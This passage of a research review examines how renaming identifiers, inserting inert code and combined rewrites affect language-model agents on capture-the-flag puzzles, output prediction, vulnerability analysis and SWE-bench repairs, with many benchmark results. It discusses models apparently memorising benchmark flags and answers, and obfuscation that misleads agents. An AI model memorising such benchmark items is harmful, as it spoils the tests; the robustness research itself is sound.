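| Kimi K2 | 48.4% (46.8–50.1) | 48.8% (47.3–50.4) |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 46.5% (45.0–48.0) | Not available |
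| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% (44.5–48.3) | 52.4% (50.7–54.0) |
| Magistral Medium 3 | 39.5% (37.6–41.4) | Not available |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly performed best and Magistral worst. Honarvar and colleagues describe performance as broadly similar across configurations, and those ranked next to each other in the middle are hard to tell apart. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since MiniMax M2.1 came close to Kimi K2, which is more than four times as large.

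The scoring method may make the models look more alike than they are. All 13 configurations tie on a version when they all solve it five times out of five or when none of them solves it, and these ties pull every score towards 50%. The models differed more on the combined versions, which some could solve and others struggled with. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the others on these and on some of the obfuscated puzzles.

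The high reasoning setting had little effect on average, but two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 gained 6.0 points, partly through a large improvement on a puzzle whose answer is a program's decimal output written in binary, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 4.3 points. For both models, the intervals for the two settings do not overlap. Qwen and Kimi barely changed.

Honarvar and colleagues included this comparison because earlier research found that more reasoning can make models do worse when a task contains distracting information. Their results do not show a general loss, even though inert code seems to be a good example of such information. They left out Claude at high reasoning, partly because of the cost, and excluded DeepSeek's results because a fault had prevented it from using its tools properly.

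Raising the reasoning setting also had mixed effects on newer models solving ordinary puzzles. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting on puzzles from NYU-CTF, a harder collection in which the agent usually has to analyse a compiled program. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% at the low setting, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra high, while OpenAI's Codex model improved from 24.1% at its baseline to 34.5% at its highest setting. With one run per puzzle, each step down for Claude amounts to only one or two puzzles.

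### Easy puzzles, short programs and older models

The experiment used puzzles that models could already solve, which made it sensitive to losses but limits how far the results generalize. Agents solved the originals almost every time, often with plenty of tokens left. On a puzzle that an agent solves only half the time, a small amount of extra work might be enough to make it fail, so renaming could lower the success rate by much more than 0.7 points. The experiment didn't test this because it included no puzzles of that kind.

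The programs are also short. The main part of *Dynastic* fits on half a page, so an agent can read the whole renamed program at once without searching for anything by name. An agent repairing a large project usually has to search by name, so the renaming result may be weak evidence about tasks where the agent must first find the right file.

Renaming also left some informative words in place, since library calls, strings and file names stayed the same. In *Primary Knowledge*, the agent reads in the instructions that `source.py` encrypted a secret file and produced `output.txt`. If it then finds three numbers labelled n, e and c, it has good reason to suspect RSA before it has looked at the program. The 97.3% solve rate therefore applies to agents that lost the programmer's names but kept most of the other hints.

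Because the puzzles are public, a model may also have memorized the flags. The transformations do not change the flag, so a remembered one would count as a success on every version and hide any drop in performance the transformations caused. Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the descriptions of 27 InterCode puzzles and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two complete flags.

This probably did not affect the earlier experiment much. A model that could recall a flag from the description could have submitted it for the obfuscated version too, but agents solved only about 5% to 12% of the obfuscated versions of the 13 puzzles that require reading. These results cannot rule out that a model remembered how to solve a puzzle, or that it needed to see familiar code before it could recall anything.

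All nine models date from 2025, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have rerun the transformed puzzles on newer models. Current agents would probably solve the original puzzles. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists classical attacks and structural weaknesses in RSA among the cryptography problems that agents reliably solved in live competitions by mid-2026. But agents already solved 98.0% of the originals in 2025, so further progress on ordinary puzzles is little indication of how much the combined insertions would still lower the solve rate.

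Newer models may not be better at capture-the-flag puzzles. Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models on 88 unmodified puzzles, 27 from InterCode and 61 from NYU-CTF. Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's, but GPT-5.4's was 5.8 points lower than GPT-5's. Each model had one try at each puzzle, so the 5.8-point difference could be due to chance. Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 InterCode puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 22 when they were run with a different scaffold and a spending limit instead of the 200,000-token budget.

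## Which kinds of renaming do harm

When Honarvar and colleagues changed every name in a puzzle and nothing else, their agents' performance fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Other experiments found drops of 20 or even 40 points. The results differ partly because researchers use "renaming" for several different changes. A new name can mean nearly the same as the old one, mean nothing, belong to an unrelated subject, or contradict what the code does.

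### Four kinds of new name

This function returns the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(scores):
    total = sum(scores)
    return total / len(scores)
```

Here it is with each kind of new name:

```python
# Synonyms
def mean(marks):
    combined = sum(marks)
    return combined / len(marks)

# Meaningless strings
def qzv(wke):
    htr = sum(wke)
    return htr / len(wke)

# Words from an unrelated subject
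def irrigate(orchards):
    rainfall = sum(orchards)
    return rainfall / len(orchards)

# Names that contradict the code
def largest(scores):
    maximum = sum(scores)
    return maximum / len(scores)
```

For the list [2, 4, 9], every version returns 15 / 3 = 5.0.

Replacing identifiers with synonyms keeps their meaning and changes only the exact words. A search for an original name such as `average` can still fail, and a well-known program becomes harder to recognise.

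Replacing names with meaningless strings removes the information they carried, so the reader has to work out from `sum` and `len`, for example, that a function computes an average. Some researchers instead use numbered placeholders such as `func1` and `var1`, which still show whether a name refers to a function or a variable.

Renaming identifiers with words from an unrelated subject also removes their original meaning, but it adds a new one. If the new name implies that a function waters trees, nobody is likely to believe it. A more plausible name, such as `count_errors`, would be harder to dismiss.

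Contradictory names point to a particular wrong answer. A reader who trusts `largest` and `maximum` will expect 9.

These differences suggest the hypothesis that removing a name's meaning does little harm if the reader can see what the code does or run it. A misleading name should do more harm, because the reader has to notice that it conflicts with the code and then trust the code over the name.

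### Describing what code is for

Most experiments that compare kinds of renaming use models that see the code once and cannot run it. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked such models to describe a program's purpose and to predict its output.

For the first job, four models summarised Python classes from the ClassEval collection and contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench collection. GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference descriptions. In one example, GPT-4o itself summarised a class that implements the game Minesweeper. It described the game when the code had its original names, but after renaming it described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned Minesweeper.

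GPT-4o's score for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. On the contest solutions, no model lost more than 6 points. Renaming removed little information from those programs, because their variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval.

A model can describe renamed code less well even when it has read the code correctly. A program that averages exam marks can be identical to one that averages rainfall, except for the names. Without those names, no reader can tell which it is.

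Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of new name on 600 code snippets: near-synonyms, numbered placeholders, and names borrowed from another, randomly chosen snippet. The borrowed names usually belong to an unrelated subject, and some of them contradict the code. The task was to determine whether a description matched a snippet, and random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 84.7% with near-synonyms, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with borrowed names. Accuracy fell in the same order for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

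Shen and colleagues tested whether the borrowed names confused the models in general or pulled them towards a specific wrong answer. They had the models choose between two descriptions, one of the actual code and one of the snippet that had supplied the names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with the original names. As the hypothesis predicts, removing information by using placeholders did not change this accuracy, but the false information in borrowed names lowered it to 76.1%.

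In another task, models had to complete a function from its first few lines. One function computed the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean, and its first line calculated the mean. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count` and the variable for the mean was renamed `even_count`, GPT-3.5 continued with code that counted odd and even numbers. Across all exercises, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with borrowed names.

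Some of these failures are hard to blame on the model. It had no description of the task, so the function's name was good evidence of what the author wanted. A programmer who had to finish a function called `even_odd_count` might well count odd and even numbers too.

Near-synonyms sometimes did more harm than placeholders. GPT-4o-mini completed 88.2% of the functions with the original names, 83.9% with placeholders and 76.4% with near-synonyms, which a small language model had picked automatically. Shen and colleagues suggest that near-synonyms can bring in associations of their own, while neutral placeholders do not.

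They also asked three models to name the type, such as a list or a number, of 317 variables whose type a reader can determine from nearby lines. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder, or with a name that suggested the wrong type, changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. So even a misleading name did little harm when the code made the answer clear.

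### Which names change

The effect also depends on whether the renamed identifier is a function or a variable inside it. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, changing the function's name harmed summaries more than changing a parameter or local variable. This makes sense because a function's name often summarises what the whole function does.

Repair models showed a different pattern. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) took small Java programs with planted bugs, replaced one identifier in each with a natural-sounding alternative, and counted how many bugs each model fixed in ten attempts. Renaming one local variable cut the share of bugs that CodeT5-base fixed from 24.8% to 12.3%, and it cut the shares of four other models by about half too. Renaming a method cut CodeT5-base's share only from 25.9% to 24.4%.

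Local variables may have mattered more here because fixing a bug requires following them closely. But these are small models that other researchers had trained specifically for repair, and they are far weaker than any current agent. The result shows that a mild renaming can make some models perform much worse, but it is weak evidence about agents.

### Predicting what code returns

In an output-prediction task, the model sees a function and an input and has to state what the function returns. The names make no difference to the answer. Le and colleagues used 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and tried four kinds of new name, including strings that look so alike that a reader can easily mix them up. They did not test synonyms. Averaging their results over the four models gives these shares of correct predictions:

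| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Words from an unrelated subject | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that contradict the code | 81.1% | 87.2% |

These results do not fit the hypothesis well. Of the four kinds of renaming, contradictory names did the least harm on LiveCodeBench and about as much as placeholders on ClassEval. Look-alike strings did the most harm on both, but besides removing meaning, they may lead a model to confuse one variable with another. Placeholders are a cleaner test of missing information, and they still lowered scores by 4 to 7 points.

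The samples are small. One ClassEval program is worth 2.7 points of a model's score, so the order within that column could easily change. But neither column suggests that false names are especially harmful when a model has to work through a calculation. A model that follows the values from line to line may hardly need the names.

False comments seem to do more harm than placeholder names. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on LiveCodeBench and on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions written by a language model. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Placeholder names lowered their scores by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on CRUXEval, where every function already has the uninformative name `f`. Comments that contradicted the code lowered scores by 16.0 and 12.0 points.

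This comparison is not quite between true and false names, because a comment can state a falsehood that a name can only hint at. The harm may also be limited to models that answer immediately. False comments were among the insertions that lowered the scores of Honarvar and colleagues' agents by only about one point.

### The puzzle of GPT-5.2

A newer and stronger model, GPT-5.2, also did much worse at output prediction after renaming. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, renamed the identifiers in CRUXEval with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. The new names therefore looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the function. Three of their 14 models had been almost perfect on the original functions:

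| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% |

The hypothesis predicts a small loss because the functions are short and everything needed to calculate the answer is visible. But GPT-5.2 lost 23 points. The other 11 models, which were smaller and much less accurate to begin with, lost between 1 and 7 points.

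However, GPT-5.2 did about as badly after changes that kept the original names. Its accuracy was 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues rewrote loops and conditions or added dead code, and 79.6% when they kept the original functions but supplied new inputs. Even on the original functions and inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2% when they told it, in a new prompt, to pay attention to types and possible errors.

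Almost any change to the benchmark's exact text thus lowered GPT-5.2's score to between 76% and 80%. The model may have memorized the published answers, or the original prompt may have suited it unusually well. Either explanation fits the pattern better than a special dependence on names. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano was more robust because it is a compressed model and less prone to overfitting, but they could not check this.

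Other models have recalled answers from these benchmarks. Le and colleagues gave models new inputs for known programs and counted how often the models answered with the output for the old input. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with contradictory names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These counts are small, but familiar names seem to help a model recall an answer. Some of the drop in performance after renaming may therefore come from models recalling fewer answers rather than understanding the code less well.

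Another experiment on CRUXEval found the opposite ranking. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, replaced one identifier at a time with random letters such as `eAJMfVcq`. In the updated version of their study, GPT-5.2's score rose from 86.0% to 87.0%, while Gemini 3's fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2's score rose slightly, while Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 68.1%.

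Their scoring was more generous. Most models could try again up to five times after learning that an answer was wrong, and each program had up to two renamed versions, which gave a model extra chances. This probably explains why eight of the nine models appeared to improve after renaming, but not why Gemini 3 got worse. Since the two studies disagree about which of these models is sensitive to names, neither is a good basis for calling any of them robust.

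### Repeating a false name without believing it

A model can also use a false name while understanding the code correctly. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript program that arranges a graph by simulating physical forces. The force that pushes points apart was named `attraction`, and the factor that slows them down was named `amplification`. When the code was readable, Claude worked out the real operations and corrected such names.

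Guzmán Lorenzo then ran the program through an obfuscator that scrambled its structure and encoded its names, and asked Claude to restore it. Claude decoded the false names and kept them in all eight standard runs. It did the same in all five runs on a second program, a shortest-path search. A false name survived in 17 runs on the first program, but in 15 of them Claude's comments still described the operation correctly.

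Three prompts that told Claude to check the names made no difference in nine runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation worked much better. False names remained in at most one run in five on the first program and in none on the second. Claude may have treated restoration as a kind of translation and aimed to copy faithfully. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs and judged the comments alone, knowing which names were false, so the exact counts need some caution. But they show that a wrong name in a model's output is weak evidence that the model misread the code.

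### Renaming in vulnerability analysis

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that renaming can harm agents. Its tasks come from CyberGym, a collection of known security flaws in open-source projects. The agent gets a whole project, usually without a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Each run was limited to $2 or 100 steps.

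GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 63.3% of the original tasks and 23.3% after renaming. Inserting dead code lowered the rate only to 53.3%, and removing comments to 58.3%. Rewriting loops as recursive functions came closest to renaming, at 31.6%. In the capture-the-flag puzzles, by contrast, every kind of inserted code did at least as much harm as renaming.

The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with about 10 to 20 tasks, each run three times. Even with 20 tasks, treating each task as one observation gives a 90% interval of roughly 16 to 64 points for the loss. The harm is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

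Zhu and colleagues also chose tasks that the same model had already solved at a higher reasoning setting. This could make any rewrite look harmful, because some tasks may be easy only in their original form. But the agent solved 66.7% of the tasks after the team reformatted the code and 65.0% after they turned `if`–`else` chains into `switch` statements, so the choice of tasks cannot explain much of a 40-point loss.

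The same study tested a second kind of renaming, *Rename with Alias*, which follows a pattern the team found in real code changes. It also lowered solve rates. The rate fell for all six combinations of model and scaffold, and the average fell from about 33% to about 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to about 37%, and the newer GPT-6 Sol's rate fell from 53% to 23%.

### Giving the code meaningful names again

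Zhu and colleagues then let the agent rewrite the code before looking for the flaw, with a separate, larger budget for the rewriting. They point out that an agent can replace confusing names with meaningful ones. When they told the agent which transformation they had used, it regained an average of 25.9 points on the simple transformations, which include renaming.

That average cannot cover all six simple rewrites, which caused an average loss of only 13.6 points. It probably covers the most harmful ones, renaming and the change to loops. If performance on renamed code recovered by that average amount, the agent would solve about 49% of the tasks, regaining roughly two-thirds of what it lost.

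The agent has to work out what the code does before it can invent accurate names. A recovery of this size would mean that the agent could understand much of the renamed code, but didn't when it went straight to looking for the flaw. The extra budget may also have helped by giving the agent longer with the code, and so may knowing that the code had been renamed.

Prompting a model to clean up the names helps less when the model sees the code only once. Shen and colleagues warned models that names might be false and told them to substitute placeholders before answering. This recovered part of the loss from borrowed names, but placeholders only remove the false meanings and don't restore the true ones, and no model returned to its original score.

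### Missing information and false information

The idea that missing names do little harm fits the results on the puzzles, where an agent could read the whole program and run it, and on the questions about variable types and the choice between two descriptions. It fits output prediction less well, since placeholders usually lowered scores by a few points even when the whole function was visible. GPT-5.2's results are the hardest to explain. Its score fell when only the prompt changed, which makes names a less likely cause, but nobody has established the actual cause.

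Whether false names do more harm than placeholders seems to depend on the task. False names did much more harm when a model had to say what code was for or continue writing it, tasks in which a reader has good reason to consult the names. They did no more harm than placeholders when a model had to calculate an output.

The vulnerability result has two possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to confusing names, which may have misled the agent into searching the wrong part of the project. Alternatively, losing the original names may have been enough to cause the harm. An agent can read any single function in a large project, but it cannot read all of them for $2, and without informative names it has little idea where to start. Running the program would not help much either, because most inputs never reach the flaw.

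Testing placeholders and false names on the same tasks would separate these explanations, but none of these agent experiments compares all four kinds of renaming that way. Honarvar and colleagues averaged the results for programming words and random characters together, Drăgoi used plausible alternative names in Java repositories, and Chen and colleagues replaced the vocabulary of projects in SWE-bench Verified. The experiments also used different models, tasks and programming languages, so the kind of name alone cannot explain their different results.

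Researchers could run most of the missing comparison with Chen and colleagues' translator, because they would need only a new word list for synonyms, meaningless strings or unrelated words. Contradictory names would take more work, because someone would have to choose them for each function.

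## Repairing whole repositories after combined rewrites

Adding four kinds of useless code to short puzzles cut agents' solve rate by 34 percentage points. Two 2026 experiments applied combined transformations to whole software projects, and agents' performance fell far less. Mahmud and colleagues found a loss of about 2 points on average and 6.7 in the worst case. Drăgoi found no clear loss, but used a scoring method that could hide one.

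### Fifty-four repairs, two scaffolds and four models

Mahmud and colleagues used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, drawn from many projects. They chose only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. They then tested Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B on every task. Qwen was small enough that they ran it on their own server.

Each model ran in two scaffolds. In mini-SWE agent, a single agent has only a command line, and everything it reads stays in one growing record. OpenCode provides separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and lets the agent pass parts of the job to subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own instructions and record.

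Each agent ran 20 times on the original version of each task and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. The loss on a task is the solve rate on the original minus the solve rate on the rewritten versions. For example, an agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the original and 17 of 20 on the rewritten versions loses 90% − 85% = 5 percentage points. Averaging these losses over the tasks in each collection gives 16 results, one for each combination of model, scaffold and collection.

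Each rewritten version combined three transformations, applied to a random share of the project's files that ranged from a few to almost all. The tool did not search for rewrites that would confuse a particular agent, so someone who did could probably cause larger losses.

### Small average losses

These are the solve rates averaged over the four models:

| Collection | Scaffold | Original | Rewritten | Loss in points |
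|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 87.71% | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 79.32% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 74.47% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 75.68% | 3.65 |

The rewriting probably lowered the solve rate slightly. The rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations and rose by less than a point in the other three. If rewriting had no effect, 13 or more falls would happen only about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss excluded zero in six combinations, and chance alone would produce about one.

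As in the puzzle experiment, the intervals treat the tasks as fixed, so a different set could give different averages.

Rewriting the code hardly changed the models' ranking by solve rate. In three of the four rows of the table, the order was the same before and after. In the fourth, OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax and Qwen changed places, but they had been only 0.2 points apart before the rewrite.

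### The effect of the scaffold

The ranking of models by robustness was much less stable. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax lost more in mini-SWE agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5 points). Opus had the largest loss in the experiment, 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, but it lost the least of the four in OpenCode on the same tasks. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, the scaffold and the tasks together, and call this pattern a jagged frontier.

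Some of this change in ranking is probably due to chance. Even if all four models lost about 2 points in every scaffold, random variation would still change their order. MiniMax's difference of 2.2 points between scaffolds could easily be chance. Qwen's difference of 5.3 points is harder to explain that way, although it is the most striking of several possible comparisons. At the least, a small loss in one scaffold does not guarantee a small loss in another.

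Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust, because mini-SWE agent had the smaller average loss on both collections. On SWE-bench Verified, the order reverses without Qwen. The other three models lost an average of about 1.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.7 in OpenCode.

The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is stronger. In OpenCode, every model lost between about 2 and 4.2 points. In mini-SWE agent, which is a simpler scaffold, Opus lost 6.7 points, but the other three models lost only about 0.3 on average.

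Scaffolds affect results on ordinary code too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer models on 642 tasks in the scaffolds mini-SWE agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap.

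*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for a collection of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 for one about reproducing published research. It also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without making it better overall. If the same is true of repairs, a rewrite could make a task harder for a model in one scaffold and have no effect in the other.

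### A few tasks with large losses

The largest average loss was Opus's 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 tasks account for roughly two-thirds of it. Opus's solve rate fell by 50 points on a task from Element Web, a chat program, and by about 35 points on each of two tasks from Open Library, an online library catalogue. On the other 23 tasks, it fell by an average of just over 2 points.

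The results for single tasks are too noisy to show that a few tasks are fragile and the rest are safe. With 20 runs on each side, only a change of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from chance. Of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, 14 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and chance alone could produce up to about 22. The largest change was an improvement. MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on the rewritten versions of a task from seaborn, a plotting library, which is a larger gain than anyone would expect from rewriting.

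The Element Web result is also odd because the program is written mainly in TypeScript, and the tool rewrites only Python. Mahmud and colleagues accepted any SWE-bench Pro project with at least one Python file that the tool could change, so the tool probably did not change the code that Opus had to repair. Changes elsewhere in the project might have made Opus perform worse, but a 50-point loss from them would be surprising. Including tasks like these may also make the average loss look smaller than it would be in projects written entirely in Python.

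The many small changes are better evidence than the few large ones. The solve rate fell in 144 of the 432 combinations, rose in 79 and stayed the same in 209. If the rewrites had no effect, falls and rises should be about equally common. This pattern suggests a slight loss across many tasks, which chance made look large in some of them. A few tasks may still be unusually sensitive. The most likely are one from the web browser qutebrowser and one from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, because each became harder in seven of the eight combinations of model and scaffold.

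### Java repairs with changes added in stages

Drăgoi tested two commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex. The 25 tasks came from SWE-rebench-V2, a collection of repair tasks in many programming languages. Eighteen were from Yasson, a library that converts Java objects to the JSON text format and back, and seven were from Google's Java library for its cloud storage service. Codex attempted 24 of the 25. Drăgoi left out tasks on which the agents never succeeded.

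Each task had four versions. The first was the original, and the second had plausible new names. The third kept those names and changed the control flow, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops and swapping the branches of `if` statements. The fourth included all these changes and reordered the methods within each class. No version had inert code inserted.

Each agent ran ten times on every version. A run's score was the percentage of the project's listed tests that passed, so a partly correct repair earned partial credit. Java code has to compile before it can be tested, so a run that left the project unable to compile scored zero. The table gives the average scores with and without those runs.

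| Version | Claude Code, all runs | Codex, all runs | Claude Code, compiled | Codex, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Renamed | 92.3% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Renamed, new control flow | 91.3% | 88.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Renamed, new control flow, reordered | 91.8% | 87.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Codex scored about the same on every version, and Claude Code scored slightly higher on the rewritten ones. None of the differences in average score was statistically significant. Among the runs that compiled, every average stayed within 0.3 points of the original version's average.

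In 46 of the 78 runs that failed to compile, the agent gave a new class or method the wrong name, even though its instructions specified the right one. The other 32 contained syntax errors, so the compilation failures had little to do with understanding the old code.

Drăgoi also ranked the four versions on each task by score. For Claude Code, the version with all the changes ranked significantly higher than the original. Drăgoi suggests that Claude relied less on remembered patterns when the code looked unfamiliar, and so read more of it. That is possible, but Claude may also have been unlucky on the original, where 4.1% of its runs failed to compile, compared with 2.4% on the version with all the changes, a difference of only about four runs.

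### Testing for equivalence

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a large effect. Drăgoi therefore also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin in either direction. Drăgoi set the margin, the largest difference judged too small to matter, at 2.5 points.

One way to run the test is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the average scores on the original and rewritten versions. The two count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2.5 and +2.5. An interval from −1 to +2 passes, but one from −6 to +6 is inconclusive, even though its centre is zero, because the true difference could be well outside the margin.

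The test confirmed equivalence for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and was inconclusive for the rest. Drăgoi describes the agents as robust in practice but says the experiment cannot prove that rewriting has no effect.

Whether a task passed depended heavily on how consistent the agent's scores were. With ten runs on each version and equal variation in both, a task can pass only if the standard deviation (how far scores typically lie from their average) is below about 3.2 points, even when the two averages match exactly. The average standard deviation on a task was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. A single run that fails to compile is enough to make a task inconclusive, because one zero among ten scores of about 94% lowers the average by more than 9 points.

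The confirmed tasks were therefore those on which an agent scored nearly the same every time. Rewriting may also have been least likely to cause trouble on these tasks. The inconclusive tasks could include real losses, real gains or neither.

A margin of 2.5 points is also less strict than it sounds. Most of the tasks that Drăgoi examined have between 100 and 400 tests. If an agent passes all 200 tests on the original and 196 on the rewritten version in every run, its scores are 100% and 98%, so the two versions count as equivalent. SWE-bench would count every repair of the rewritten version as a failure, and the solve rate would fall from 100% to 0%. If only a few of the 200 tests concern the bug, an agent could leave the bug in place and stay within the margin.

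The thesis provides fairly good evidence that rewriting did not make these agents damage working code, but weaker evidence that they completed as many repairs as before.

### Why the losses were smaller than in the puzzles

Mahmud and colleagues probably found small losses because their tool changed much less of the code than in the one-file puzzles, where inserted code surrounded the few lines that mattered. Their transformations targeted a median of 6.9% of the lines in SWE-bench Verified projects and 7.7% in SWE-bench Pro projects. These figures leave out inserted lines, so the true share is somewhat higher. Scoring cannot explain the small losses, because Mahmud and colleagues gave no partial credit either.

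The rewrites were also milder. Only five of the 14 transformations add inert code. When the tool draws three at random, it picks two or more of those five about 27% of the time and none about 23% of the time. Most versions therefore lacked the mixture of inserted code that did so much harm in the puzzles, and Drăgoi's versions had no inserted code.

The new names were also milder than the unrelated words and random characters that Honarvar and colleagues used. This difference cannot be the main reason for the gap, because the combined insertions greatly reduced performance on the puzzles even when the original names were kept.

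The choice of names may matter more when comparing repair experiments. Chen and colleagues, who also used mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, found that replacing names throughout each project lowered performance by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and that all their changes together lowered it by 6.0 to 14.4 points, so repair agents are not robust to every kind of rewriting.

Feedback from running code may have helped, as Drăgoi expected, since a repair agent can run the project's existing tests after each edit. But the puzzle agents could run code too, so this is only a partial explanation. A repair may also require understanding only a small part of a project, so most of the rewritten code would be irrelevant.

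Finally, the repair agents seem to have had more room for extra work than the puzzle agents. Nearly all the puzzle failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit. In Drăgoi's experiment, a typical run used about 1.2 million tokens with Claude Code and 2 million with Codex. More than nine-tenths of those tokens were earlier text that the scaffold sent to the model again at each step, so the real difference depends on how each experiment counted repeated text. Mahmud and colleagues' agents also spent up to 22.9% more on rewritten code in successful runs. Some of those runs might have failed under a tight limit.

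### Renaming against combinations

Neither experiment can show whether combined transformations do more harm than renaming. Mahmud and colleagues always drew three transformations together, so they never tested one alone. Because the draws were random, researchers could compare the roughly 1,850 runs that included renaming with the other 6,800 or so on rewritten code. This would give the average effect of including renaming instead of another transformation, but only for the few local variables that the tool classifies as safe to rename.

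Drăgoi tested renaming alone, and it lowered neither agent's score by more than a fraction of a point. The versions with more changes did no worse, so there was no loss to attribute to renaming or the other changes. The experiment never applied the new control flow or method order without renaming, so it would have missed any effect that appears only with the original names.

Drăgoi's results provide little evidence about harder repairs, because they cover only 25 tasks from two libraries and average scores were above 93% whenever the code compiled. Mahmud and colleagues' tasks left more room for performance to drop, but they also came from the set that Opus 4.5 could already solve.

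## Whether combined transformations do more harm than their parts add up to

Unlike the repair experiments, the capture-the-flag experiment tested each kind of inserted code alone as well as all four together. The solve rate was 98.0% on the original puzzles, 97.0% with comments, 95.1% with inert branches, 94.3% with inert functions, 88.5% with inert loops and 64.0% with all four. Whether the combination did more harm than the sum of its parts depends on how we add up the separate losses.

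### Three ways to add up the losses

The simplest way to predict the combined effect is to add the separate losses in percentage points. These are 1.0, 2.9, 3.7 and 9.5 points, or 17.1 in total, which gives a predicted solve rate of 80.9%.

Multiplying assumes that each kind of insertion separately causes a certain share of otherwise successful runs to fail. Inserting loops lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 88.5%, or about 90% of the original rate. The corresponding ratios were 96% for functions, 97% for branches and 99% for comments. Multiplying 98.0% by all four ratios predicts a success rate of 81.8% for the combined insertions.

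We can also compare the losses using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A solve rate of 98.0% means odds of 49 to 1. Loops reduced the odds to 7.7 to 1, a factor of 6.4. Functions reduced them by a factor of 3.0, branches by 2.5 and comments by 1.5. Dividing 49 by all four factors leaves odds of about 0.68 to 1, a solve rate of 40%. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, so that they can subtract instead of divide. The four separate losses add up to about 4.3 in log-odds, but the combined version lost only 3.3.

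The right-hand column repeats the calculation without the three puzzles that require no reading.

| | All 16 puzzles | The other 13, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by adding points | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Predicted by multiplying ratios | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| Predicted by adding log-odds | 40.4% | 34.4% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 55.7% |

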